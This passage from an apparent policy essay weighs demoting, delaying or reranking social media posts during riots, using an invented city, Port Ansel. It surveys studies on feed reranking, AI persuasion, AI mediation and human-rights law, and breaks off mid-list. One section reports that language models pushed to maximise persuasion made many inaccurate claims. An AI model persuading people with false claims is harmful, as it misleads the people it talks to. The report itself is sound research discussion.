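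These cases come from people who were looking for mistakes, so they don't show how often assistants are wrong. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has a better check. Since February 2026 its reporters have routinely put neutral questions to Grok, ChatGPT and several of Google's Gemini models just before publishing a fact-check. They found errors from several assistants, including wrong locations for war footage, and concluded that people could not rely on the assistants in breaking news. The test is hard, though, because fact-checkers mostly choose claims that are confusing people.

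Some of the problem is unavoidable, because at nine on Friday evening nobody in Port Ansel outside the hospital and the police station knows whether the student is alive. An assistant that says the student's condition is not publicly known, and gives the time of its latest information, is more useful than one that guesses correctly.

### Two degrees warmer

AI can sort posts for hostility as well as incitement. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested the effect of using AI to move hostile posts lower in people's feeds on X, without the company's help. Their study appeared in *Science* in 2025.

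Volunteers installed a browser extension that intercepted each batch of posts from X and sent it to the researchers' server. A language model there checked every political post for eight things, such as hatred of the other party, support for political violence, and distrust of other people. A post that showed at least four of the eight counted as hostile. About three seconds later, the server sent the batch back in a new order.

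In July and August 2024, 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans completed the ten-day study. Their feeds stayed the same for the first three days. For the next seven, one group saw hostile posts much lower in their feeds, which cut the number they saw by 91%. Another group saw extra hostile posts. Each had a comparison group whose feeds were not changed.

Afterwards, everyone rated their feelings toward the other party's supporters from 0 degrees (very cold) to 100 (very warm). People who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group, and those who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. The claim that reordering a feed can shift attitudes by several years' worth of change comes from this experiment. It is accurate, but American attitudes change by only about two degrees in three years.

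The reordering also reduced anger by about five points out of 100 and sadness by about four, based on questions the extension showed people as they scrolled. By the end of the study, there was no clear difference in their emotions. A brief effect might be enough if a city only needs people to be calmer for one night, but nobody was rioting near these volunteers, and an angry post about a political party is easier to put aside than a riot on the next street.

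About three-quarters of the participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, but they had agreed to take part and could uninstall the extension.

Deciding what counts as hostile would also be harder during unrest. A post saying "Nobody should trust this police force" expresses distrust, but it may be sound advice after two deaths in police custody. Requiring four signs of hostility protects many such posts, but a furious and accurate account of police violence could easily show four.

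*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* ran for much longer, from September 2024 to February 2025, and reordered feeds on Facebook and Reddit as well as X. It compared five methods with the platforms' ordinary rankings. Affective polarization fell slightly on average, with the gap between people's feelings about the two parties narrowing by 1.5 degrees. Part of this change came from people feeling less warmly towards their own party.

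Two of the methods had a clear effect on their own. One ranked posts higher for compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and lower for insults and outrage. The other added news from 95 reputable outlets across the political spectrum. Promoting constructive posts without demoting hostile ones had no clear effect, though the trial was too small to show that the lack of demotion was the reason.

Participants spent about 20 seconds less a day on Facebook and about 20 seconds more on X, so these changes would not necessarily ruin a platform's business. They also reported slightly worse experiences, mainly when the researchers had added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes. The researchers expect larger effects if a platform changed everyone's feed, because people who post for attention would adapt. That is plausible, and the effects might also have been larger if the extension had changed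 what people saw on their phones. For unrest, though, these results matter less than the finding that support for partisan violence did not change.

### Posts that both sides like

A platform can use bridging-based ranking, which favours posts that opposed groups both approve of, instead of demoting hostility. X uses a version of it to choose which user-written notes to attach to misleading posts, and Polis, an online discussion tool, uses it to find points of agreement. Both have had varying success, according to *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect* (2024).

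A simple version multiplies the two groups' approval ratings instead of averaging them, so a post that either side hates scores close to zero. The figures for Port Ansel are invented.

| Post | Marchers who approve | Police families who approve | Average | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for an inquiry into the two deaths | 90% | 10% | 50% | 9% |
| Hospital's film of the student | 45% | 40% | 42.5% | 18% |
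| False claim that migrants started the trouble | 40% | 40% | 40% | 16% |
| "Every officer deserves to burn" | 44% | 0% | 22% | 0% |

Bridging ranks the film first and the threat last, as it should. But it also moves the call for an inquiry from first place to third, because the people who would be investigated don't like it. A government could therefore push that call down by asking for bridging, without mentioning the deaths, just as it could by asking for balance. The false claim about migrants now ranks above the call for an inquiry, because two groups that hate each other can still agree to blame a third. A platform could count migrants as a group too, but someone would then have to decide during a crisis which groups to include.

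One of the five methods in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* used a language model to predict which political posts both average Democrats and average Republicans would find valuable, and showed people those posts. By itself, this method had no clear effect on polarization.

### One word in a thousand

Facebook ran the most notorious experiment of this kind. From 11 to 18 January 2012, it changed the feeds of 689,003 users, according to Science-Based Medicine's *Did Facebook and PNAS violate human research protections in an unethical experiment*. Some users saw fewer posts with positive words, and others saw fewer with negative words. The researchers then counted the emotional words in these users' own posts.

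People who saw fewer negative posts wrote slightly more positively, and people who saw fewer positive ones wrote slightly more negatively. The largest change was about one word in a thousand. With so many users, that difference was statistically significant, but it is very weak evidence that a platform can calm a crowd by hiding negative posts. Word counts are also a poor measure of mood, since an angry person can use a positive word sarcastically, as in "great, more tear gas".

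The results appeared in June 2014 in the leading scientific journal *PNAS* and caused an uproar. *Emotional Contagion*, a section of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, describes the two main complaints, which were that users had agreed to nothing beyond Facebook's terms of service and that no outside body had meaningfully reviewed the study's ethics. The journal soon published an *Editorial Expression of Concern* about consent and the chance to opt out.

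The experiment had a small effect but made people very angry. *Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments* argues that the imbalance of power between researchers and users upset people more than anything the experiment did to them. That fits the facts well, because Facebook had shown that it could adjust hundreds of thousands of people's feeds to see how they would feel, and that users would learn of it only if the company chose to publish. Jeffrey Hancock, one of the three researchers on the Facebook study, later worked with Piccardi on the study of X, whose participants all knew they were in an experiment and had installed the software themselves.

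### Can an assistant talk people round?

A conversation with an AI can change people's minds much more than a reordered feed can. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

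A conversation with GPT-4o changed people's opinions about 40% more than reading a persuasive message it had written, and more than a third of the conversation's effect remained a month later. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than one point. Facts, or claims that sounded like facts, mattered more. Models told to give plenty of information shifted opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could.

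Instructing one version of GPT-4o to use information lowered the share of its claims that fact-checking rated accurate to 62%, from 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points. That combination made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which nearly 30%, or six or seven, were inaccurate. Errors like these harm public debate when the subject is tax policy, but in Port Ansel one of them might be a claim that a closed bridge is open.

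The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told a model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more convincing. A model that produces many claims quickly also seems to make more mistakes. So a government that wanted an assistant to persuade people to stay at home would gain little by letting it lie, but might get falsehoods anyway if it pushed the assistant to be as persuasive as possible.

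Speed and length also explain much of AI's advantage over people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set language models against elite debaters, including four world champions, who had researched the issues and could win cash prizes. The AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. But when the researchers made it write about 50 words at a time and wait about 90 seconds before replying, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Someone in a crowd watching for police has no time to read 300-word replies, so the AI might have much less of an advantage there.

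Unusually, the same team also tested what people did. AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting participants to give real money to Save the Children. This shows that AI can influence behaviour as well as survey answers. However, giving a little money to a popular charity is much easier than leaving a crowd that includes a family member.

Everyone in these studies had also signed up to talk. A person who thinks the police have just killed a student may not want to spend ten minutes discussing it with a chatbot, especially if the mayor recommends the chatbot.

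### A mediator made of software

An assistant can also help people agree with each other without trying to persuade them of a position chosen in advance. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) trained a language model, the Habermas machine, to act as a mediator. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who wrote about how free discussion can lead to agreement.

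Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics* explains how the sessions worked. Each person in a group wrote an opinion on a subject such as immigration or universal childcare. The model drafted several statements that the whole group might accept. People ranked and criticised the drafts, the model revised them, and the group chose a winner.

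The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain, who preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators and found them clearer, more informative and less biased. Their views often moved closer together afterwards. The researchers rightly worried that a mediator might just write down what the majority thinks. When they analysed the text, they found that successful statements respected the majority position but also included the dissenters' points. They got similar results with an online citizens' assembly that reflected the British population.

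This is the most attractive use of AI in this field, because participants can see the statement, object to it and vote it down. It suits the weeks before or after a riot better than the riot itself. In Port Ansel, marchers and police families might well agree that nobody should threaten people's homes and that an independent judge should investigate the two deaths. But only the authorities can appoint the judge, and if they refuse, the marchers will have another reason to be angry.

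*Computation and Deliberation*, a post on the Communications of the ACM blog, accepts that the results are sound but argues that AI should support the human side of deliberation. The human side matters more after violence than in a discussion of childcare. A respected imam or a retired police officer can sit with a bereaved family and promise to come back next week. The British participants also had no reason to be afraid of each other. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* points out that there has been much speculation about AI mediators but little empirical work on them.

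### How could anyone test this during unrest?

The reordering, persuasion and mediation trials mostly measured feelings, opinions and clicks, and none involved people caught up in a riot. Somewhat larger samples would still reveal little about violence because so few people riot. If one user in 10,000 took part in a riot, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* would have included about one rioter.

A trial of individuals could still answer some useful questions, but researchers would have to prepare it in calm months. They could recruit a few thousand volunteers in each of several cities with a history of unrest and explain that the order of their feeds might change if trouble started. Volunteers should be able to switch the changes off at any time. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) explains how to reorder feeds with a browser extension without the platform's cooperation. Most people follow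 a riot on their phones, though, so a realistic trial would probably need the platform's help.

Nobody should go without a warning for the sake of a comparison group. The platform would remove the arsonists' post for everyone and send everyone evacuation notices. Researchers would randomise only choices where they did not know which option was better. For instance, half the volunteers might see the hospital's film alone, and half with a note about the two earlier deaths and the missing inquiry. The note might keep people angry or make them trust the film more.

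The next day, researchers could ask whether each volunteer knew that the student was alive and which streets had been dangerous, and how they felt about the police and the marchers. They should also ask about the march and the demand for an inquiry. If one group felt calmer but had never heard of the two deaths, then what it was shown had kept people ignorant, and the researchers should report that as a harm.

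The data would be dangerous because a vengeful police force would want a record of who read about the march or said they had joined it. Researchers should avoid collecting locations or asking about crimes, and should delete names as soon as they can. The mayor and the police should have no say in the messages and no access to individual answers. An independent committee that includes people from the affected neighbourhoods would need to approve the plan beforehand and be able to stop the trial overnight.

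Testing whether a measure leads to fewer burned buildings would require changing the feeds of whole cities, and it would take hundreds of cities or districts for the same reason that a trial of shutdowns would. A platform could publicly announce what it would do and when, then introduce the measure in different places in random order. It could not ask every user for consent, so it should test only mild measures that it would be willing to defend in public, such as adding an extra step before people forward a message that has already been forwarded many times.

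The volunteers' consent does not cover the people whose posts would appear lower in the volunteers' feeds. A woman who films the police beating her neighbour might lose a few dozen viewers in a small trial, but in a citywide one she could lose most of her audience on the night when it might help prevent another beating. Researchers would have to exempt posts like hers from demotion, which would require a classifier that can tell a report of violence from a call for it.

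## What are the strongest arguments for and against?

Even if a classifier could always tell a report of violence from a call for violence, people would still disagree about whether a platform should use it to calm a city, because some objections are not about the classifier's errors.

### People under attack

The families in the Port Ansel flats provide the simplest argument for acting:

1. People have a right to be safe in their homes, and in communal violence those under attack often belong to a minority.
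2. Posts that name targets or urge revenge make attacks more likely.
3. An author whose post reaches fewer people for an hour loses far less than a family whose home burns down.
4. A platform should therefore reduce the reach of such posts at once, before it is sure what they mean.

The English riots of 2024 fit the first premise closely. Drury, Ball and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the riots in Bristol, Hanley and Tamworth from videos, arrest data and interviews in *Understanding the 2024 Summer Riots in the UK*. They think it is inaccurate to call these events protests, because the crowds had largely come to attack asylum seekers' accommodation and, in Hanley, went on to attack mosques. The disorder in Tamworth lasted six hours, and anyone sheltering from it would have given little weight to a stranger's right to have a post spread widely.

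The third premise is the weak one, because the person who loses an audience may belong to the group under attack. If a Muslim shopkeeper warns his street by posting a threat he has just received, and the platform hides the post for an hour, his neighbours have an hour less to leave. The argument is strongest for demoting posts that threaten people or tell a crowd where to go, and much weaker for demoting everything that sounds angry.

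### Turning down what the feed turned up

Defenders of demotion often add that platforms created the problem, because feeds that rank by engagement give angry posts extra reach. They argue that nobody has a right to that reach, and that a company removing it is correcting its own interference rather than censoring anyone, since everyone can still post. The audit of X by Morosini and colleagues gives some support to the claim that engagement ranking amplifies angry posts.

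But this argument supports a permanent change to ranking much better than an emergency one, because if the feed is distorted, it is distorted in calm periods too. A company that leaves the feed alone while anger keeps people scrolling, then changes it when the mayor asks, is not restoring balance.

There is also no natural level of anger to restore. If people in Port Ansel learned of the two deaths in custody only because relatives wrote furious posts that spread widely, then the feed that exaggerated the anger also spread true news that no official had given them.

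### An hour for the facts to arrive

False rumours are especially dangerous in the first hours, when nobody can yet disprove them. Supporters argue that a platform should briefly slow an alarming claim while someone checks it, because holding back a post, unlike a murder, can be undone. Even an hour can matter. Drury and colleagues found that false reports spreading during the riot in Hanley partly determined where the crowd went next.

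But delaying a rumour helps only if somebody uses the time to refute it. A rumour that doubles its audience every ten minutes goes from 100 people to 6,400 in an hour. If the platform holds it back from nine until ten, it reaches 6,400 people at eleven instead of ten, unless the hospital has posted its film by then.

Delay does more harm when the complaint is true. In *Letter from Birmingham Jail*, King (1963) wrote that for Black Americans "Wait" had almost always meant "Never". He described how merchants in Birmingham, Alabama, promised in September 1962 to take down humiliating racial signs from their stores, and civil rights campaigners suspended all demonstrations in return. Months later the signs were still up.

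Martin Luther King Jr. accepted some delays. His Birmingham campaign postponed its own protests until after a mayoral run-off so that nobody could use them to confuse the issues. But the campaigners chose that delay and knew when it would end, whereas someone whose post is quietly slowed by a platform has no say in the delay and probably doesn't know about it.

### Milder than a curfew

Officials facing a riot will act in some way. If the alternatives are a curfew, tear gas or an internet shutdown, and ranking posts lower would harm fewer people less severely, they should try that first. This argument is persuasive as a comparison with force, because ranking a post lower doesn't cause the physical injuries that force can.

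The argument assumes that demotion would replace the harsher measures. But in October 2026, the French government pursued curfews, a possible block and limits on live video at the same time, so governments might use demotion alongside such measures.

A mild measure is also easier to repeat. A mayor might impose a curfew only once in ten years, because shops close and voters complain, but could ask platforms every month to demote posts. Being milder than a shutdown is also a weak argument for demotion, since there is no good reason to expect a general shutdown to reduce riots.

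### Peace without justice

King wrote his letter to eight clergymen who had called the Birmingham demonstrations "unwise and untimely". His answer is still the best-known objection to calm as a goal:

1. A town can be quiet and deeply unjust at the same time.
2. Groups that benefit from an injustice seldom give it up without pressure.
3. Peaceful protest applies pressure by creating a tension that people cannot ignore.
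4. Anyone who removes the tension and leaves the injustice in place is helping to preserve the injustice.

King called the result "a negative peace which is the absence of tension", in contrast to "a positive peace which is the presence of justice". He compared injustice to a boil that cannot heal while it is covered. A feed that helped Port Ansel forget the two deaths would hide an injustice and so keep it from being remedied.

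But the letter doesn't defend the arsonists. King wrote that he had "earnestly opposed violent tension", and the marches the clergymen criticised were peaceful. He also wrote that society must "protect the robbed and punish the robber", a principle that supports taking down the address of the flats.

King rejected the idea that peaceful protesters should stop because their protest might provoke violence. He compared this to condemning a robbed man for having money. If a gang in Port Ansel threatened to attack the marchers, a platform that followed his reasoning would remove the gang's threats and leave up the posts about the march.

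King's argument is harder to apply when people disagree about who is suffering the injustice. According to Drury and colleagues, the English rioters of 2024 saw white English people as the victims, so some of them may have thought they were exposing a hidden wrong. King could explain why segregation was unjust, for example by pointing out that Alabama imposed its laws on Black citizens while preventing many of them from voting. A technology company that tried to make its ranking system spare only just causes would have to make a judgement like that about every cause in every country, and most people would not trust it to do so. To avoid these judgements, the company would have to act on threats and violence alone, whatever the cause.

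### What people in danger need to see

One argument against filtering is that people caught in a riot have to decide within minutes whether to leave, and only others on the spot know which streets are safe. A filter strict enough to stop rumours will also stop some warnings, so on this view platforms should leave the raw reports alone and let people judge for themselves. *Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies* (Drury, Carter and colleagues, 2019), a review of decades of research, gives this argument some support. It reports that ordinary people, not professionals, save most lives in disasters, and that people who feel they are getting too little information become more anxious.

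Much of that research concerns fires, floods and earthquakes, where everyone faces the same danger. In a riot, some of the people reading the posts are causing the danger. If a public message tells the Port Ansel families to leave by the back gate, the men with petrol can read it and wait there. That is a reason to send some warnings directly to the people at risk, which is different from withholding the warnings from them.

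Another objection is that a platform that demotes violent footage during unrest will hide police abuses when they are most likely to happen. A classifier may have trouble telling police violence against marchers from violence by marchers, so it will demote both. This protects abusive officers, because public anger at such footage often forces an inquiry.

Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) supports that last step. He studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972 and found that nonviolent protest drove news coverage of civil rights, particularly when police or vigilantes attacked the protesters. The organisers understood this and often scheduled Southern protests for the morning so that film could be flown to New York for the evening news. They chose Selma partly because it was near television stations in Montgomery. An emergency setting that demoted footage of beatings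 would have worked against them.

Defenders of demotion can reply that the same footage may set off revenge attacks on people who had nothing to do with the beating, and that it may be five years old. A platform could leave the footage up behind a warning and stop it from playing automatically. Hiding it from the public while saving a copy for investigators would be a worse compromise, because it would preserve the evidence but reduce the pressure to investigate.

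### Being managed

The objections so far concern what people might lose, but *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2018) describes a wrong that doesn't depend on a bad outcome. It defines manipulation as hidden influence that subverts someone's power to make decisions. People who don't know they are being steered can't resist or consider the motives of whoever is steering them. Liberal democracy depends on respect for people's ability to decide for themselves, so secretly calming people wrongs them even if it works.

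Critics of secretly calming people's feeds argue that the authorities are treating angry citizens as something to contain rather than as people with something to say. Seeing a calmer feed is nothing like living under segregation, but Martin Luther King Jr. made a related complaint when he wrote, borrowing from the philosopher Martin Buber, that segregation reduced persons to "the status of things".

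The British government has planned this kind of influence. *'Mind control'* (Cobain, 2019), an article in the online newspaper Middle East Eye, reported that officials had prepared social media campaigns for use after terrorist attacks and designed them to look like a spontaneous public response. Officials meant the hashtags, vigils and flowers to steer people towards grief instead of anger. After the 2017 London Bridge attack, local officials received the message "We're sending you a hundred imams".

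The planners were trying to prevent serious harm, because anger after an Islamist attack can turn into attacks on ordinary Muslims. VOX-Pol's *Spoofing, Truthing, and Social Proofing* argues that the authorities cannot prevent every attack, that public reactions follow patterns, and that their tone can be influenced. The grief people express is also usually real, even when they lay flowers at a bridge in response to a hashtag that planners invented.

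But a council can organise a vigil under its own name, just as Boston openly took part in televising James Brown's concert. Hiding the organiser helps only when some people would react differently if they knew. In that case, the planners are withholding something those people would have wanted to consider.

Openness may not be enough, either. Some philosophers argue that manipulation can be done openly, as in an obvious guilt trip. For example, the mayor of Port Ansel could tell the marchers on television that the next injured child will be their fault. Everyone would know who was speaking and why, but the message would still pressure people without giving them a good reason to go home.

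Critics also predict that secretly shaping what people see to calm them will destroy trust once they find out. The uproar over Facebook's 2012 emotion experiment shows that people resent covert manipulation, but not that they stop believing official warnings afterwards. If they do, a fire brigade that had no part in the deception might post a genuine evacuation notice a year later and find that half the residents assume it is another trick.

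### Powers that stay and mistakes that spread

Critics argue that temporary measures tend to become permanent. Frightened people readily accept new powers, and whoever receives those powers soon finds other uses for them and usually decides when the emergency is over. France's proposal for a standing power to block platforms and Facebook's decision to permanently stop recommending civic groups both fit this pattern.

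However, Facebook soon withdrew many of its other election measures. A company may have commercial reasons to return to normal, but a government that benefits from a quieter public lacks that incentive. The prediction is therefore more convincing for governments than for platforms, and most convincing for a platform that needs a government's approval.

The last major objection, which is specific to AI, is that a single model deciding what everybody sees can be much more dangerous than many less accurate editors deciding separately. Suppose ten newspaper editors each have a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a true story about a police killing, and they decide independently. The chance that all ten reject it is one in ten billion. If one model ranks everybody's feed and has a 5% chance of making the same mistake, there is a 5% chance that hardly anyone sees the story.

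Human editors don't always decide independently, as newsrooms in Kenya and Milwaukee showed when they agreed to hold back news. Engineers who find an error in a single model can also correct it everywhere within hours, which nobody can do with ten thousand human moderators. But someone has to notice the error first, and that is harder when the model wrongly hides a story, because people rarely complain about stories they haven't seen.

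### Does unrest help its cause?

Some people who want a riot calmed argue that violence only hurts the rioters' own cause, while some who object argue that nobody listens until there is violence. Researchers have tested both claims.

Wasow looked at the riots that followed King's murder in April 1968. Places that had riots differed in many other ways from places that didn't, so comparing them directly would be misleading. He therefore used rainfall, which keeps people indoors and does not depend on local politics. He estimated how much less violent protest there was where it rained in the week after the murder, then checked whether those places voted differently that November, looking only at counties that were at least 90% white.

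Wasow estimates that the violence moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5% to 7.9%, depending on the method. The Republican candidate, Richard Nixon, narrowly beat Hubert Humphrey. When Wasow simulated the election 10,000 times without 137 of the violent protests, Humphrey won about 75% of the time. The simulations assume his estimate is correct, so they show how much the effect might have mattered but don't add evidence for the estimate.

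Peaceful protest had the opposite effect. The Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6% to 2.5% in counties near nonviolent protests. The share of Americans who called civil rights the country's most important problem rose from about 5% in December 1962 to 48% by the middle of 1963, the year of the Birmingham campaign.

The rainfall method works only if rain affected votes through the riots and in no other way. Mellon points out in *Rain, rain, go away* that researchers have used weather to study the effects of many different things, and rain might influence an outcome through any of them. He lists 194 possible problems and thinks they cast doubt on every study that uses the method. Wasow partly answers this objection by showing that rain earlier or later in April 1968, when there were few riots, did not predict how people voted. It probably would have if rain generally affected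 votes for reasons unrelated to the riots.

Evidence from the 1992 Los Angeles riot points in the other direction, at least locally. The riot began after a jury acquitted four white police officers who had been filmed beating Rodney King, a Black man, and 54 people died. About a month later, Californians voted on funding for public schools and universities. In the part of Los Angeles nearest the riot, support for school funding had risen by about five percentage points since a similar vote in 1990, relative to support for university funding. There was almost no such change across California as a whole. Support rose among white voters and by more among Black voters, apparently because the riot brought new people into politics rather than changing many minds. Wasow cites this research.

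The two findings can both be true. People in Los Angeles lived near the schools in question and perhaps near the rioters, while most of Nixon's new voters saw the riots of 1968 only in the news. Riots could therefore bring more money to local schools and still help Nixon win the national election. Wasow also cites studies that link the unrest of the 1960s to higher welfare spending under some conditions, and others that link it to higher spending on police.

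Ryan Enos, one of the political scientists who studied Los Angeles, warns against applying the lessons of the 1960s today. He notes in Blei's article for the *Stanford Social Innovation Review* that racial politics has changed and that the riots of that decade were far more destructive than recent ones. A critic of Wasow in *Current Affairs* (2020) objects to how researchers frame such questions, arguing that the questions they choose shape how everyone sees the world. The concern is fair here, because asking whether a riot won votes leaves out whether the police stopped beating people.

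If Wasow is right, people who support Port Ansel's marchers have a strong reason to want the fire prevented and the march seen. Calming the whole feed would prevent the fire but make the march less visible. Even so, a platform shouldn't decide what to demote by predicting which side will benefit, because it would then be choosing which causes succeed.

### Do crowds panic, or riot without thinking?

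Officials sometimes justify hiding information by saying that crowds panic or turn into mindless mobs. Early crowd theorists similarly thought that people in a crowd lost their sense of self and caught each other's emotions like a disease.

Psychologists such as Stephen Reicher, Clifford Stott and John Drury argue instead that people in a crowd often start to think of themselves as "we" rather than "I", and follow the group's ideas about how to behave. This helps explain why even rioters usually choose their targets. In the three English riots of 2024 that Drury and colleagues studied, the crowds targeted asylum seekers' accommodation and mosques, and the researchers found no looting.

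A platform that demotes everything from a march could make violence more likely, by convincing peaceful marchers that it has taken sides against all of them. The police can have a similar effect. Reicher explains in Scientific American that most crowds contain some people who want violence and others who don't. If the police treat them all as dangerous, people who came peacefully experience force, conclude that the police are in the wrong, and may come to see violence as acceptable and join in. Nobody appears to have tested whether demoting posts has the same effect.

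The English riots did not follow that pattern. Drury and colleagues found no evidence that police action had turned peaceful crowds violent, and much of the violence seemed planned, so fairer treatment might have done little to calm those crowds on the day.

Only about half of the people in each crowd took part in the disorder. Others watched, and some cheered. The researchers found no sign that anyone openly objected, but they suggest that some people may have disapproved and stayed quiet because they thought everyone else approved. If so, letting people see that others like them oppose the violence could work better than hiding angry posts. The wave of riots ended after large counter-demonstrations on 7 August, but police also made many arrests, and the researchers do not know whether the demonstrations were the cause. They also could not interview rioters, so they inferred motives from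 things like chants and flags.

Drury, Carter and colleagues report that several reviews and case studies have found panic to be rare in emergencies. People often help each other, including strangers. Some freeze and some look after only themselves, but neither is mass panic. Officials who expect panic may still withhold information, which can cause the trouble they fear. *Mass Casualty Decontamination in a Chemical or Radiological/ Nuclear Incident* describes how people may refuse decontamination when nobody has told them why they need it.

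*The influence of belief in disaster myths on first responders' decision-making* (Alkalai Tavori, Marciano and Adini, 2026) reviews 21 studies of how such beliefs affect police, fire and ambulance services. Fourteen dealt with the belief that the public will panic. The review links belief in disaster myths to tighter central control and less information for the public, but only one of the 21 tested the link by comparing people who held the beliefs with people who didn't. The evidence about how fear of panic affects what officials do is therefore much weaker than the evidence that panic is rare.

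Officials may sometimes be the ones who panic. Clarke and Chess (2008), in *Elites and Panic*, argue this from examples such as the American anthrax attacks of 2001, though they call their argument "evocative, not definitive". Tierney (2003), in *Disaster Beliefs and Institutional Interests*, adds that the idea of a fragile public suits organisations that want more influence over how a country handles emergencies. Their interest doesn't make the idea false, but it is a good reason to ask for evidence.

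The risk of panic is therefore a poor reason to hide an evacuation warning or news of a death. The post with the address is dangerous because a few men will read it calmly and follow the directions, so the argument about panic doesn't apply to it.

### Where the two sides part

Most people on both sides would take down the address of the flats, and few would openly defend hiding the call for an inquiry. They disagree about the posts in between, and part of that disagreement can be written as a formula. Let p be the probability that a post is incitement, H the harm that demoting it would prevent if it is, and C the harm of demoting it if it is innocent. Demoting the post does more good than harm on average when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, which means when

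p > C / (C + H)

Someone who thinks H is 20 times as large as C will demote any post with a probability above about 5%. In the earlier example from Port Ansel, that includes the address (0.65), the neighbour's plea (0.45) and the rumour (0.20). Someone who thinks the two harms are equal will demote only posts above 50%, which means only the address. A better classifier would help both of them by scoring the plea nearer to zero, but they would still have to judge how many silenced pleas are as bad as one missed address.

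Supporters and opponents also judge the results over different periods. Demoting angry posts on Saturday might save a family that night, but it might also help the police avoid an inquiry for another year. Someone who counts the homes burned by Sunday will call it a success, while someone who counts deaths in custody over the next ten years may not.

People's experience of violence and the police affects which mistake they fear more. Someone who has hidden from a mob will worry more that a platform will miss a threat, while someone whose brother died in police custody will worry more that it will suppress footage of police abuse. Either may be right about their own city, which is a reason to doubt that the same moderation settings would work everywhere.

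The deepest disagreement is about whether platforms may secretly influence people. Some critics would accept a platform secretly demoting one false post if this were certain to save a life and nobody would ever find out. They object to mistakes and abuse, so better evidence or stronger safeguards could change their minds. Other critics would still insist on telling people, because they think everyone is entitled to know when someone is trying to manage them, and no experiment could disprove that belief.

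## Who may legitimately ask for it?

Someone who would let a platform secretly calm a feed to save a life might still not want the mayor of Port Ansel to decide when to do it. The mayor has the best legal claim to ask for calm, because he can declare an emergency, but he also gains the most if people stop talking, because many of the marchers want him to resign.

That is the usual situation, as in most of the protest shutdowns of 2025 and the British officials' complaints about posts on two-tier policing.

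A judge with a personal stake in a case can hand it to another judge, but a mayor with a similar conflict can't step aside when a block of flats is about to burn, because the city has no other mayor or police force. So the law rarely stops interested officials from asking. Instead, it limits what they may ask for and lets someone else review the request, though often much too late.

### What human-rights law allows

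The main treaty is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which binds more than 170 countries. Article 19 protects the freedom to seek, receive and share information. A government may restrict that freedom only if the restriction is provided for by law, pursues a legitimate aim such as public order or the rights of others, and is necessary and proportionate. United Nations guidance on hate speech sets out these three tests.

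Taking down the address in Port Ansel passes the test easily. Most countries have a law against threats, the residents have a right to life, and nothing milder would keep the address from people who might join in. Hiding posts about the march does not pass as easily. Saving the mayor's job is not a legitimate aim, but he will instead cite public order, which is one. Necessity therefore matters most, because he would have to explain why he needed to hide posts about the whole march when removing one post would have dealt with the threat.

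Article 20 obliges governments to restrict some speech. They must prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. To keep governments from stretching that duty, experts meeting in Morocco in 2012 agreed on a test, which appears in OHCHR's *Rabat Plan of Action* (2013), a document from the UN human rights office. It has six parts:

- the context, such as whether attacks are already happening;
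- the speaker's position and influence over the audience;
- the speaker's intent;
- the content and form of the statement, including how direct it is;
- how widely it spreads;
- how likely it is to lead to action against the group, and how soon.

A statement must meet all six criteria before it counts as a crime. *Threshold test* (2022), a one-page guide, explains that the bar is high because limits on expression must remain an exception.

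The false rumour about the student fails the test because it contains no call to action. Article 20 does not cover the post with the address either, because police families are not a national, racial or religious group, but ordinary criminal law protects them. If the men had planned to burn a mosque, both Article 20 and criminal law would apply.

The Rabat test suits prosecutors, who have weeks to prepare, better than moderators, who may have only an hour and can seldom establish what an author intended. A platform may have good grounds to remove a post without treating its author as a criminal. The UN guidance also accepts that governments may restrict some speech below the Rabat threshold if they meet the three tests of Article 19.

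The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 37 (2020) on the right of peaceful assembly* is the standard interpretation of Article 21, which protects peaceful assembly. The Carter Center, which monitors elections, lists among its standards the committee's rule that states must not "block or hinder Internet connectivity in relation to peaceful assemblies". The rule also covers interference aimed at one area or one technology. Under the general comment, a few people throwing stones do not make the whole march violent, so the mayor could not use a dozen arsonists as grounds for cutting off 20,000 marchers.

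The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights goes further, maintaining that internet shutdowns contravene international law, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Impact of new technologies on the promotion and protection of human rights*. It adds that network providers could challenge shutdown requests and keep customers informed. But neither the High Commissioner nor the committee can make a government reconnect anyone, which leaves much to the courts.

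### The French ruling

France's emergency law of 1955 lets the interior minister cut off an online service that incites or glorifies terrorism. When the government blocked TikTok in New Caledonia in May 2024, it relied instead on "exceptional circumstances", a doctrine that French judges developed during the First World War. The doctrine lets officials exceed their normal powers if the existing rules give them no way to act and the measure is indispensable.

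Two rights groups and three individuals challenged the block before France's highest administrative court, which ruled on 1 April 2025. The judges accepted that freedom of expression now includes access to social networks. They also accepted that a government could block one without a specific law, on three conditions, set out in the Conseil d'État's *In exceptional circumstances, the government may temporarily suspend access*:

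1. The block is essential for dealing with particularly serious events.
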